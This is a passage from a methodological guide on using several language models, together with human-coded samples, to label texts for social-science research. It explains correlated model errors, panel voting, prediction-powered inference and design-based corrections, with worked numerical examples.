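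More information about real people also helps. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes simulations built from long interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The simulations reproduced these people's answers to a general survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In Ku's study, models received each person's real answers to some questions and predicted their answers to others. The predictions were right 52% of the time, within 6 points of a conventional program trained on other people in the survey. Accuracy ranged from 67% for party attitudes to 23% for views on Taiwan's sovereignty, so a researcher could reasonably use the models to fill in answers about parties but not about Taiwan's sovereignty.

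Researchers can also ask a smaller sample of real people the same questions and use their answers to correct the simulated ones. Even biased simulated answers then make the estimate more precise, though only slightly if they predict real people's answers poorly.

Argyle and colleagues say that researchers who rely on simulated answers alone should state what they want to draw conclusions about, choose a matching test of success in advance, and validate the model in every study. Reproducing average support for a policy does not show that a model can reproduce differences between groups.

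This standard is hardest to meet where simulation is most attractive, such as with hard-to-reach people, because there are few real answers to test against. A small test can also mislead. Cummins split his 85 people in half and chose the configuration that best matched the correlation in one half, where it gave 0.17 and the real figure was 0.165. In the other half, the same configuration gave −0.02 and the real figure was 0.36. With the 500 ANES respondents, the chosen configuration held up much better, scoring 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second.

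## Whether using several models removes the dependence

A researcher who doesn't want her finding to depend on one model can have several models label every text, then average their scores or take the majority label. This works well when the models make different mistakes, but it does little to correct mistakes they share.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose k models score the same texts. Each model has a bias, which is its average error, and its errors also vary around that average from text to text. If this variation has the same variance σ² for every model, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, the error variance of the average score is

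σ² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

With five models and unrelated errors (r = 0), the variance falls to a fifth. At r = 0.6 it falls only to 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, or 68% of one model's variance, and even a thousand models couldn't bring it below 60%. The same result can be put as a number of independent models:

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Five models with r = 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones.

The formula leaves out bias. The bias of an average is the average of the models' biases, so biases cancel only if the models err in opposite directions. In the earlier example of two equally accurate models, Model A produced a false gap of 4 points and Model B produced the same gap in reverse, so averaging them would give the correct answer of zero. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that the direction of error does vary between models, and that leniency makes online content look safer than it is while a preference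 for neutral labels makes public opinion look more moderate. But if every model misses the indirect phrasing that one group prefers, the average has the same false gap as each model alone. This can happen even when r is low. If three models all score every text five points too high but their errors are otherwise unrelated, r is 0 and the average is still five points too high.

In the literacy trial that Yang and Wang reanalysed, the eight models seem to share an error. Each model's scores gave a smaller effect than the human raters' scores did, so no average of the eight estimates could reach the human figure. Averaging the scores before running the regression might raise the estimate a little by removing some of their noise.

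Majority votes also help less when models share errors. If three models each label 80% of texts correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they make identical mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single model.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

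Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't ensure that their mistakes differ. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

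These results are compatible with Yang and Wang's finding that strong models disagree on 16% to 38% of questions. For example, two hypothetical models could each be right 70% of the time, give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions that both get wrong, and still disagree that often.

| | Share of questions | Do the two answers match? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | Yes |
| Only one right | 20% | No |
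| Both wrong, same answer | 12% | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | 8% | No |

The models disagree on 28% of the questions, which is enough to change a study's result, yet they share far more mistakes than chance would produce. With unrelated errors, both would be wrong on only 9% of the questions (0.3 × 0.3) instead of 20%. The correlation between their errors is

(0.20 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.52

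Averaging two models' answers can help with the 20% of questions that only one model gets right, but it helps much less with the 20% that both get wrong.

Shared mistakes also make it risky to check one model's labels against another's. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct if the key contained the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

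A researcher who checks one model's labels against a stronger model's can still misjudge how accurate they are. Suppose the first model's yes-or-no labels are 80% accurate and the stronger model's are 90% accurate. If their mistakes are independent, the models agree on 74% of the texts, and the first model's labels look less accurate than they are. If the stronger model is wrong only on texts that the first model also got wrong, they agree on 90%, and the labels look more accurate than they are. The researcher can't tell from the agreement rate which case applies.

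### How many independent votes a panel provides

Several research teams have converted such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 configurations to check labels for online shopping data.

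| Panel | Votes | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Unanimous agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Nine models with the same accuracy but independent errors would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

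The panels also differed in whether they beat their best member. In *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than every individual configuration. In Kohli's test, the panel was about as accurate as the best model on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But Kohli could identify the best model only because the correct answers were available. For a researcher without human labels, a panel is still a reasonable protection against picking a bad model.

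Mixing weak and strong models gives more independent votes but not necessarily better labels. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between the open-weight models and leading proprietary ones. A panel of five open-weight and six leading proprietary models gave the equivalent of 3.8 independent votes. On one dataset this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% achieved by GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%.

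Researchers can also make a statistical error by treating each model's vote as a separate observation. If ten models label 100 texts, there are 1,000 votes but still only 100 texts. When Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 items from one set of questions, a test that counted every vote separately gave a significant result in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each item once.

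### Why the errors coincide

Models may share some errors simply because certain questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used; Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. When they fitted a statistical model that gave each question its own difficulty, the excess correlations between language models became much weaker, and some turned slightly negative.

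However, with this method, a weakness that the models share can look like difficulty in the questions. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlations almost disappeared, because the questions those models tended to get wrong counted as hard. The correlations returned as they added other companies' models. On the leaderboard with more varied models, they also found groups that matched the models' developers and families better than any subject speciality, which suggests that some errors come from a shared origin.

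Kohli avoided part of this problem by measuring each item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. Difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall compared with independent models. The rest isn't necessarily due to shared training, because an item can be easy for people and hard for every language model.

Hard texts and shared training can both lead several models to make the same mistake, which averaging their labels won't correct. If every model has only a 40% chance of recognising sarcasm in a speech, most of a large panel will usually misread it, even if the models have nothing else in common. A model with different training might correct a mistake that comes from shared training, but if the texts are hard for every model, the researcher may need human coders or a clearer codebook.

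Mistakes in the reference labels can also make models appear to share errors, particularly when the models are accurate. Suppose two models each mislabel 5% of texts on a yes-or-no task, independently, and 3.3% of the reference labels are wrong. Where the reference label is wrong, both models usually give the right answer and are both marked wrong. Each model then appears to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors have a correlation of about 0.35, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. This could explain part of the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among models with accuracies of 91% to 93%, and part of the finding by Kim and colleagues that better models share more errors.

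### Student marks and forecasts

Marking essays is more like social science labelling than answering multiple-choice questions is. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models bunched their marks towards the middle of the scale. When human marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. If a new teaching method raised human marks by 10 points and the models compressed that gain to the same extent, a study using any of them would report a gain of about 3 points.

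All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% that independent errors would have produced. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.78, even after Corsi and colleagues allowed for the human mark. Averaging the models' marks did not remove the compression, and the average was not detectably more accurate than the best single model at any university. But the best model varied by university and by measure of accuracy, so averaging still protected a user from choosing badly. Agreement among the models was also no guide to accuracy, since they agreed most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they matched the human marks least well.

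The human marks were an imperfect standard. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on psychology degrees in which the correlation between two human markers on compulsory units ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If a marker was too harsh on a good essay and all three models marked it accurately, the models would be counted as sharing an error. Noise in the human marks would also make the compression look stronger than it was. That noise is unlikely to explain all of the compression, though, because the models undermarked first-class work by about 12 points on average and overmarked work below 50 by about as much.

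Forecasting has a clearer standard of accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on each of 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise".

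The correlations are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so every model's error includes the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who ignore the questions and each other, and pick random probabilities around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the outcomes are "yes", the outcomes have a standard deviation of 50 points, and the correlation between the forecasters' errors is

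0.5² / (0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.86

The models' average errors are more convincing evidence. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, so an average of their forecasts would still be about 11 points too high.

Spiro also tested whether people had taken on the models' errors. This matters for labelling too, since human reference labels are an independent check only if the coders don't get their answers from a language model. Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecasts before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open at both times. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but also towards the actual outcomes. After allowing for the shift towards the outcomes, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, so it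 can't rule out an influence of that size. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters, and less experienced people might rely on a model more.

### Where panels have worked well

The best results for a panel of models come from *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to study party positions in 235 manifestos in 21 languages. Each model summarised what a manifesto said about an issue such as immigration. Each then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without, which gave 18 scores to average for each issue.

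On most issues, the models' average scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with surveys of country experts. When Benoit and colleagues split the experts in an existing survey into two random groups, the groups' average scores typically correlated at about 0.90, so the models could hardly have done better. The team then repeated the analysis with three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. This panel's scores correlated at about 0.95 with the first panel's, so for this task the choice of panel made little difference to how the parties ranked, though it could still change a small gap between groups of parties.

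Averaging explains only part of the agreement with the experts. The correlations stayed high whichever model wrote the summary or gave the score, although they were highest for the average. Manifestos are also long documents written to make a party's position clear, so they give a model much more information than it has when labelling an ambiguous sentence.

On one issue, whether to move power from central to regional government, the models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. Benoit and colleagues found that almost no manifesto opposed such a move, while the experts placed parties across the whole scale, presumably because they knew things about the parties that the manifestos left out. The models may have read the manifestos correctly, but a researcher who wanted the parties' real positions would have had the wrong measure from every model, and could not have detected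 the problem by comparing the models.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Doshi and colleagues in which models assessed business plans. Single assessments were often inconsistent and biased, but averages over several models, prompts and assigned roles came closer to the judgement of human experts. Camuffo and colleagues recommend at least three rewordings of each prompt, repeated runs, and models from at least two families where possible.

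A majority vote can hide a consistent difference between models, as their own test shows. Six models compared the same two business plans 20 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose plan A every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose plan B 85% of the time. The other four mostly chose A, so a majority vote would have picked A and hidden Claude's usual choice of B. The test used a single pair of plans with no correct answer, so it can't show which model was right.

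When models disagree a lot, Camuffo and colleagues suggest replacing the simple vote with a method such as Dawid–Skene, which weights each model by its estimated reliability. The standard version assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true label. If several models make the same mistake, their agreement makes them look reliable, and the method can give the mistake more weight. Kohli found that this and another form of weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent models.

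Adding more votes doesn't always make labels more accurate. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about American elections, a majority vote of three models generally matched human labels better than single models did, especially when the models came from different families, but a vote of five did slightly worse. Voting across prompts for the same model mainly makes its labels more consistent. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that agreement rose to 0.95 with ten prompts, but warns that the labels were not necessarily more correct.

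The disagreements among a panel of models can be more useful than the panel's average. Nakamura and colleagues propose that researchers have people read the texts on which the models disagree, and use these cases to clarify the codebook before labelling the rest. This directs human effort to ambiguous texts, but it misses any text that all the models misread in the same way, so people also need to read some of the texts on which the models agree.

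### When many studies use the same model

Shared error can also build up across a literature. Suppose 20 research teams each compare the same two kinds of writer, using new samples of 500 texts per group, and all use Model A from the earlier example. The true gap is zero, but the model creates a false gap of 4 points. Each study has a standard error of 2.5 points, so about seven of the 20 results would be statistically significant and about 19 would point in the same direction. Combining all 20 would give a gap of about 4 points with a standard error of 0.56, about seven standard errors from zero.

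The 20 studies have independent samples of texts, so averaging their results reduces the sampling error and makes the combined result look convincing. The labelling error remains because all 20 measured their texts with the same faulty instrument. A similar problem arises when many teams analyse one dataset. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) points out that if every team ran an identical analysis, a standard meta-analysis would count the same data once per team, because it treats the results as independent.

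If the 20 teams had used different models, the averaging formula would apply to the models' biases. Suppose the false gaps vary from model to model with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. With unrelated biases, the combined result would typically be off by 0.9 points because of labelling error. With a correlation of 0.5 between the biases, it would be off by

4 × √(0.5 + 0.5/20) ≈ 2.9 points

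Using several models would reduce the dependence, but by much less than the number of studies suggests. It would also let reviewers compare results across models.

Studies that use the same model are most likely to be wrong in the same direction when they ask the same question about similar texts. The risk is lower for studies on unrelated subjects because a model's bias can change with the task, as Gemma-3-27B's did between the literacy trial and the Russian television study. Within one subject, a reviewer can check for a shared bias by grouping results by model, if the papers name the exact version they used.

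## Correcting estimates with a human-coded sample

Averaging several models leaves the errors they share, but a researcher can correct for those too by having people code a random sample of her texts. She uses a model to label the whole collection, measures its average error in the sample, and subtracts that error from her result. She doesn't need to know why the model makes mistakes, or which of the other texts it mislabeled.

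In the earlier two-group example, 20% of the 5,000 texts in each group are true cases, but Model A labels 22% of group 1 and 18% of group 2 as cases. Suppose people code another 250 texts from each group, Model A labels them too, and the samples happen to have the same rates as the full groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True cases among the 250 coded texts | 50 (20%) | 50 (20%) |
| Coded texts that Model A flags | 55 (22%) | 45 (18%) |
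| Model A's average error | +2 points | −2 points |
| Model A's rate in the 5,000 texts | 22% | 18% |
| Corrected rate | 20% | 20% |

The false gap of 4 points disappears. It would also disappear with Model B, which made the opposite errors, because the correction would add 2 points to group 1 and subtract 2 from group 2. Real samples vary by chance, so the corrected gap is zero only on average, and two models will rarely give the same corrected estimate. But the choice of model no longer biases the estimate and mainly affects its precision.

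*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of a corrected rate. In simpler notation, it is

p(1 − p)/N + (w − d²)/n

where p is the share of texts the model flags, N is the number of texts with only a model label, w is the share of labels that are wrong, d is the average error and n is the number of coded texts. For Model A, w is 0.06 in group 1 and 0.10 in group 2. Adding the variances of the two groups and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the corrected gap.

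| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a significant gap if none exists | Chance of a significant gap if group 1 is truly 4 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's labels alone | 0.8 points | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 250 human codes per group alone | 3.6 points | 5% | 20% |
| Model A's labels, corrected | 2.6 points | 5% | 33% |

The corrected analysis still misses a true gap of 4 points about two times in three. Labelling more texts with the model would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 250 human-coded texts. With 50,000 texts per group instead of 5,000, the standard error falls only to 2.5 points. To detect the gap 80% of the time, the researcher would need people to code about 1,100 texts per group, compared with nearly 1,600 without the model. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this calculation, so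 she can check whether she can afford the study before hiring coders.

### Prediction-powered inference

The calculation in the example is the simplest case of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for many kinds of scientific data. For an average, the corrected estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ]

The first sum runs over the N uncoded texts, where f(X̃ᵢ) is the model's label. The second runs over the n coded texts and compares the model's label with the human label, Yⱼ. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the second term the rectifier. They point out that survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator.

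The method also works for regression coefficients. In a linear regression with the label as the outcome, the researcher first fits the regression to the model's labels. She then regresses the model's errors in the coded sample on the same explanatory variables. The coefficients from this second regression estimate the bias that the labelling errors add, so she subtracts them from the corresponding coefficients in the first.

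If the model labels badly, this estimate can be less precise than one from the human codes alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the model's labels by a number λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to 0 uses only the human codes, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. In the two-group example, the best values of λ are about 0.76 for group 1 and 0.67 for group 2, and they reduce the standard error from 2.6 to 2.4 points.

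With the best λ, the variance of a corrected average equals the variance from the human codes alone multiplied by

1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)

where ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. This puts a limit on how much human work a model can save. Even with an unlimited number of uncoded texts, a correlation of 0.7 saves about half the human coding and a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%.

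In practice the researcher has to estimate λ from the coded sample, and a small sample gives a poor estimate. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out when the tuned method does worse than human codes alone. For normally distributed data, the correlation between the model's labels and the human codes has to be at least 1/√(n − 2) before the labels help. That is about 0.10 with 100 coded texts and 0.21 with 25. A competent model will usually exceed this threshold on a common category but may not on a rare or subtle one. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) adds that model labels are often good for some kinds of text and poor for others, so using all of them can give a worse result than using only the good ones.

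### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, designed a similar correction for social scientists. It replaces each text's label with a corrected value, called a pseudo-outcome:

ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ) × (yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the human label for text i, and ĝᵢ is a prediction of that label based on the language model's label and anything else the researcher knows about the text. Rᵢ is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the researcher selected it for coding.

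Suppose the researcher selects 5% of the texts for coding, so that 1/π is 20. An uncoded text with a prediction of 0.2 keeps the value 0.2. If a coder reads another text with the same prediction and finds hate speech, its value becomes 0.2 + 20 × 0.8 = 16.2. The value can exceed 1 because each coded text represents 20 texts, and the values are correct on average. She then runs her regression on the pseudo-outcomes.

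The researcher divides the texts into several parts and predicts each part with a program trained on the coded texts in the other parts. A text's own human label therefore never influences its prediction. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it in large samples, because the researcher set the selection probabilities and knows them exactly.

Those probabilities don't have to be equal. If remote jobs are rare, she could code 20% of the advertisements that the model flagged and 2% of the rest, with weights of 5 and 50 respectively. But every advertisement must have some chance of selection. If she coded only flagged advertisements, she would never see the remote jobs that the model missed, and no formula could correct for them.

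Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. For 17 of them, they estimated how common each category was, using 100 human labels and an older open model, Flan-UL2. Two of these datasets show the effect of the model's quality.

| | Misinformation | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's labels | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| Bias using model labels alone | 9.0 points | 34.8 points |
| Bias after correction | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
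| Typical error using human labels alone | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Typical error after correction | 4.3 points | 4.9 points |

The correction removed the bias in both cases, but a poor model added almost nothing to the 100 human labels. In the remaining dataset, on bills in the US Congress, the correction reduced the error in regression coefficients by 14% compared with human labels alone, and by 31% when the prompt included five worked examples.

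All these methods assume that the coded sample represents the texts in the study. Coding last year's posts doesn't measure the model's errors on this year's, and coding a sample before a provider updates the model doesn't measure the new version's errors. If the researcher also uses the coded texts to improve her prompt, the model will look better on those texts than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the general requirement that the predictions be independent of the data used for the correction. If she has too few human labels to set some aside, she can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which trains a classifier and corrects its errors with the same sample by rotating which part is used for each purpose.

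### Choosing which texts people code

Random selection spends much of the coders' time on texts that the model labels correctly. Confidence-driven inference, the method of Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, directs more of that time to likely mistakes. The researcher asks the model for a label and then for the probability that the label is right. As human codes come in, she trains a program to predict the model's error from its stated confidence, and sets each text's chance of selection in proportion to

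√(predicted squared error)

For yes-or-no labels, the squared error is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. Texts that the model mislabels 25% of the time are therefore five times as likely to go to a coder as texts it mislabels 1% of the time. For an average, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [λĤᵢ + (Hᵢ − λĤᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ]

where N is now the total number of texts, Ĥᵢ is the model's label, Hᵢ is the human one and ξᵢ is 1 for coded texts. The division by πᵢ undoes the uneven selection, and λ again controls how much weight the model's labels get.

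Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on five estimates about politeness, attitudes to global warming and political bias. With 500 human codes, the method's results were as precise as those from about 650 to 2,100 human codes without a model. Random selection with λ fixed at 1 was less reliable, and for both politeness estimates it did slightly worse on average than human codes alone. GPT-4o's labels matched people's most closely on the global warming headlines, but using only those labels gave an estimated effect with the wrong sign.

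The gains depend on the model being less confident when it is wrong. If it confidently applies the wrong definition, few of the affected texts will go to the coders. The estimate would remain unbiased, but each confident mistake the coders found would carry a large weight and could change the result a lot. Choosing some texts purely at random limits the weights, and the version that Baumann and colleagues tested used 10% random selection.

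### Tests of 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues tried 21 ways of using a human-coded sample to test their 2,361 hypotheses. The methods differed in how they selected texts for human coding and in whether they used the human codes alone, combined them with model labels, or combined the two and applied a correction. Those that used model labels also differed in how they chose the model.

With 100 human codes and no model, about 10% of the null hypotheses gave a false positive. Replacing some of the model's labels with human codes, without any correction, left the rate at 30% to 38%. If people code 100 of 10,000 texts, for example, the model's errors remain in the other 9,900. Mixing labels this way is an easy mistake to make because it seems natural to use the best label available for each text.

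Confidence-driven inference lowered the false positive rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human codes, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably. However, the corrected analyses missed real effects much more often than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points. Choosing the model that did best on the coded sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the overall risk of a wrong conclusion by about 4 points. How the texts were selected made little difference.

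Baumann and colleagues describe the extra missed effects as an inherent trade-off, not a failure of the methods. They are right about the comparison with uncorrected mixtures. Uncorrected labels miss few effects partly because they produce significant results so readily. In the two-group example, Model A's labels alone almost always give a significant gap, whether or not one exists, so their perfect detection rate for true gaps is meaningless. The corrected analysis detects a true gap only a third of the time because 250 codes per group don't contain enough information to do better.

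The comparison with human codes alone is harder to explain this way, since those also give valid results. Baumann and colleagues varied the significance threshold to compare the approaches at equal false positive rates. With 1,000 human codes, using the codes alone missed the fewest effects at every rate. A well-tuned correction should in theory do at least as well, so at least some of the missed effects are probably due to the correction methods.

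The size of the datasets may be part of the reason. None had more than about 10,000 texts, and some in the comparison had fewer than 2,000. If people code 1,000 of 1,600 texts, the model can add information about only the other 600. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.7 would reduce the variance by about 18%, compared with almost 49% in an archive of 100,000 texts. The smaller gain could easily disappear once the researcher has to estimate λ or train a prediction program.

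Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) got more favourable results in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They used four datasets and labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and measured how far each estimated coefficient was from the one based on all the human labels. On average, both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning were more accurate than human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did better of the two, but on one dataset, about misinformation, it was worse than human labels alone, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. They started at 200 human labels because the corrections were unstable with fewer.

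*LUCID* (2026) reports a much larger gain. In regressions on the steps of language models' mathematical reasoning, design-based supervised learning with 200 expert labels had less than a seventh of the error of using the expert labels alone. The advantage disappeared by about 1,200 labels, and between roughly 2,900 and 17,000 the expert labels alone did slightly better. For a simple average, a sevenfold reduction would require a correlation of about 0.99 between model and expert labels, so much of the gain probably arose because the regression was unstable with only 200 labels.

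Correction is likely to be worthwhile for a researcher with a large archive, a few hundred human codes and a model that agrees well with them. With a small collection, it may be simpler to code as many texts as possible by hand and not use the model. In either case, the researcher should also report the estimate from the human codes alone, which doesn't depend on the model and requires no additional coding.

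### When the human codes are wrong

A correction moves the estimate towards what the coders would have found if they had read every text. Suppose that the coders in the two-group example recognise every true case in group 1 but miss a tenth of those in group 2, where writers express the idea less directly. The true rate is 20% in both groups, but the coders would find 20% in group 1 and 18% in group 2. Coding more texts would not remove this false gap of 2 points from the corrected estimate.

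Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 texts, some of them hard for everyone, with a true effect of 1. The standard correction, using the majority label of two coders, gave estimates far too low, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. Using two coders didn't solve the problem because they tended to make the same mistakes on the hard texts, as language models do.

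Their remedy is to have an expert review some of the coded texts. The method assumes that the expert is right and uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. The researcher can send the expert more of the texts on which the coders disagreed, but must also include some on which they agreed, to find the mistakes they share. The two corrections removed almost all the bias in the simulation. In two of the three simulated scenarios and in a test on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, they also gave estimates with 10% to 17% less error than using the expert's labels alone.

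Egami and Shin propose a correction that needs no human codes. It uses at least three models and estimates their error rates from how often they agree. It can handle labels used as outcomes or as explanatory variables, whereas the original version of design-based supervised learning covers only outcomes. The method depends on the models' errors being independent among texts with the same true label and similar measured features. If all the models make more errors on long or complicated texts, the method can account for this, provided that the features capture length and complexity.

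This assumption is weaker than complete independence, but it is still demanding given the evidence that models share errors. With more than three models, the researcher can test the assumption statistically, though the test could miss a mistake that all the models make in the same way. Egami and Shin present their method as a complement to human codes and explain how to combine the two. They also cite a method by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that allows the models' errors to be related in any way, but it produces a range of possible estimates and requires outside information, such as limits on each model's accuracy.

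### Unclear concepts and small subgroups

Correcting an estimate doesn't settle what the study should measure. If the codebook is unclear about whether an insult about someone's skill counts as toxic, the coders will decide for themselves, and the corrected estimate will reflect their decision. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* warns that language models don't resolve conceptual ambiguity and may amplify it. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language models at all to label concepts on which experts substantively disagree. If the only problem is an unclear codebook, the researcher can improve it, but she needs to do so before the coders start on the sample, since codes made under two sets of rules don't measure the same thing.

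A sample can also be large enough for the main result but too small for a subgroup. Suppose the researcher wants a separate estimate for a region that accounts for 5% of the texts in group 2. The region has 250 of the 5,000 texts, but only 12 or 13 of the 250 coded ones, and perhaps two or three of those are true cases. If Model A's error rates are the same there, the corrected rate for the region has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. She could instead apply the correction for all of group 2 to the region, but this would introduce a new bias if the model made different errors there.

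It is better to select more texts from the region from the start. Coding 100 of them would reduce the standard error to about 4 points, and the weights would keep the extra texts from distorting the overall result. When a study reports several estimates, each may need more codes from a different part of the archive. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) cites a method by Ye and Yoganarasimhan for dividing a fixed number of human labels between several estimates. It also cites theory by Kluger and Bates for coding in more than one wave, so that a researcher can use the first codes to decide where she needs more, as long as she records the probability of selection at every stage.

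## Testing a pipeline and reporting the model it used

A human-coded sample can correct an estimate, but it doesn't show why the labels were wrong or whether another model would have led to a different conclusion. A researcher can learn a lot about both from a few tests, most of which are easy to run once the pipeline exists. She should choose the tests before she sees her main result, because afterward it is easy to keep adjusting them until they give the answer she wants.

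Suppose again that she is comparing how often Conservative and Labour MPs take right-wing economic positions, using 5,000 speeches from each party.

### Fixing the configuration and the analysis

Before labelling the full archive, she writes down the model snapshot, prompt, settings, parsing rule, treatment of refusals and the regression that will give the main result. She also lists the other models she will try and what would make her exclude one. Preregistration means putting this plan on a public register with a date. Its main purpose here is to prevent her from searching for a preferred result, which Baumann and colleagues showed is easy to do.

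The researcher can't write a good prompt without trying it on real speeches, so she has to do some work before writing the plan. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* divides this work into exploring prompts, selecting one and evaluating it. She must keep the speeches for the final evaluation out of the first two stages and take any worked examples in the prompt from the development speeches. She can also hide the party column until she has fixed the prompt, so that she can't favour the wording that gives a larger gap between parties.

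The same guide advises setting a target in advance for agreement with the human labels, based on what the study needs. Overall accuracy is a poor target for comparing two groups, because even a model that is 99% accurate can distort the gap between them by up to 2 points. A more realistic target is for the model's average error in one party to be within 2 points of that in the other.

Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research*, treat preregistration as optional. They argue that researchers need to be free to improve prompts as they work, and that a human-coded sample can reassure readers just as well if it shows that the model's errors are unrelated to the variables in the study. This is reasonable when the sample is large enough to show that, but many samples are too small.

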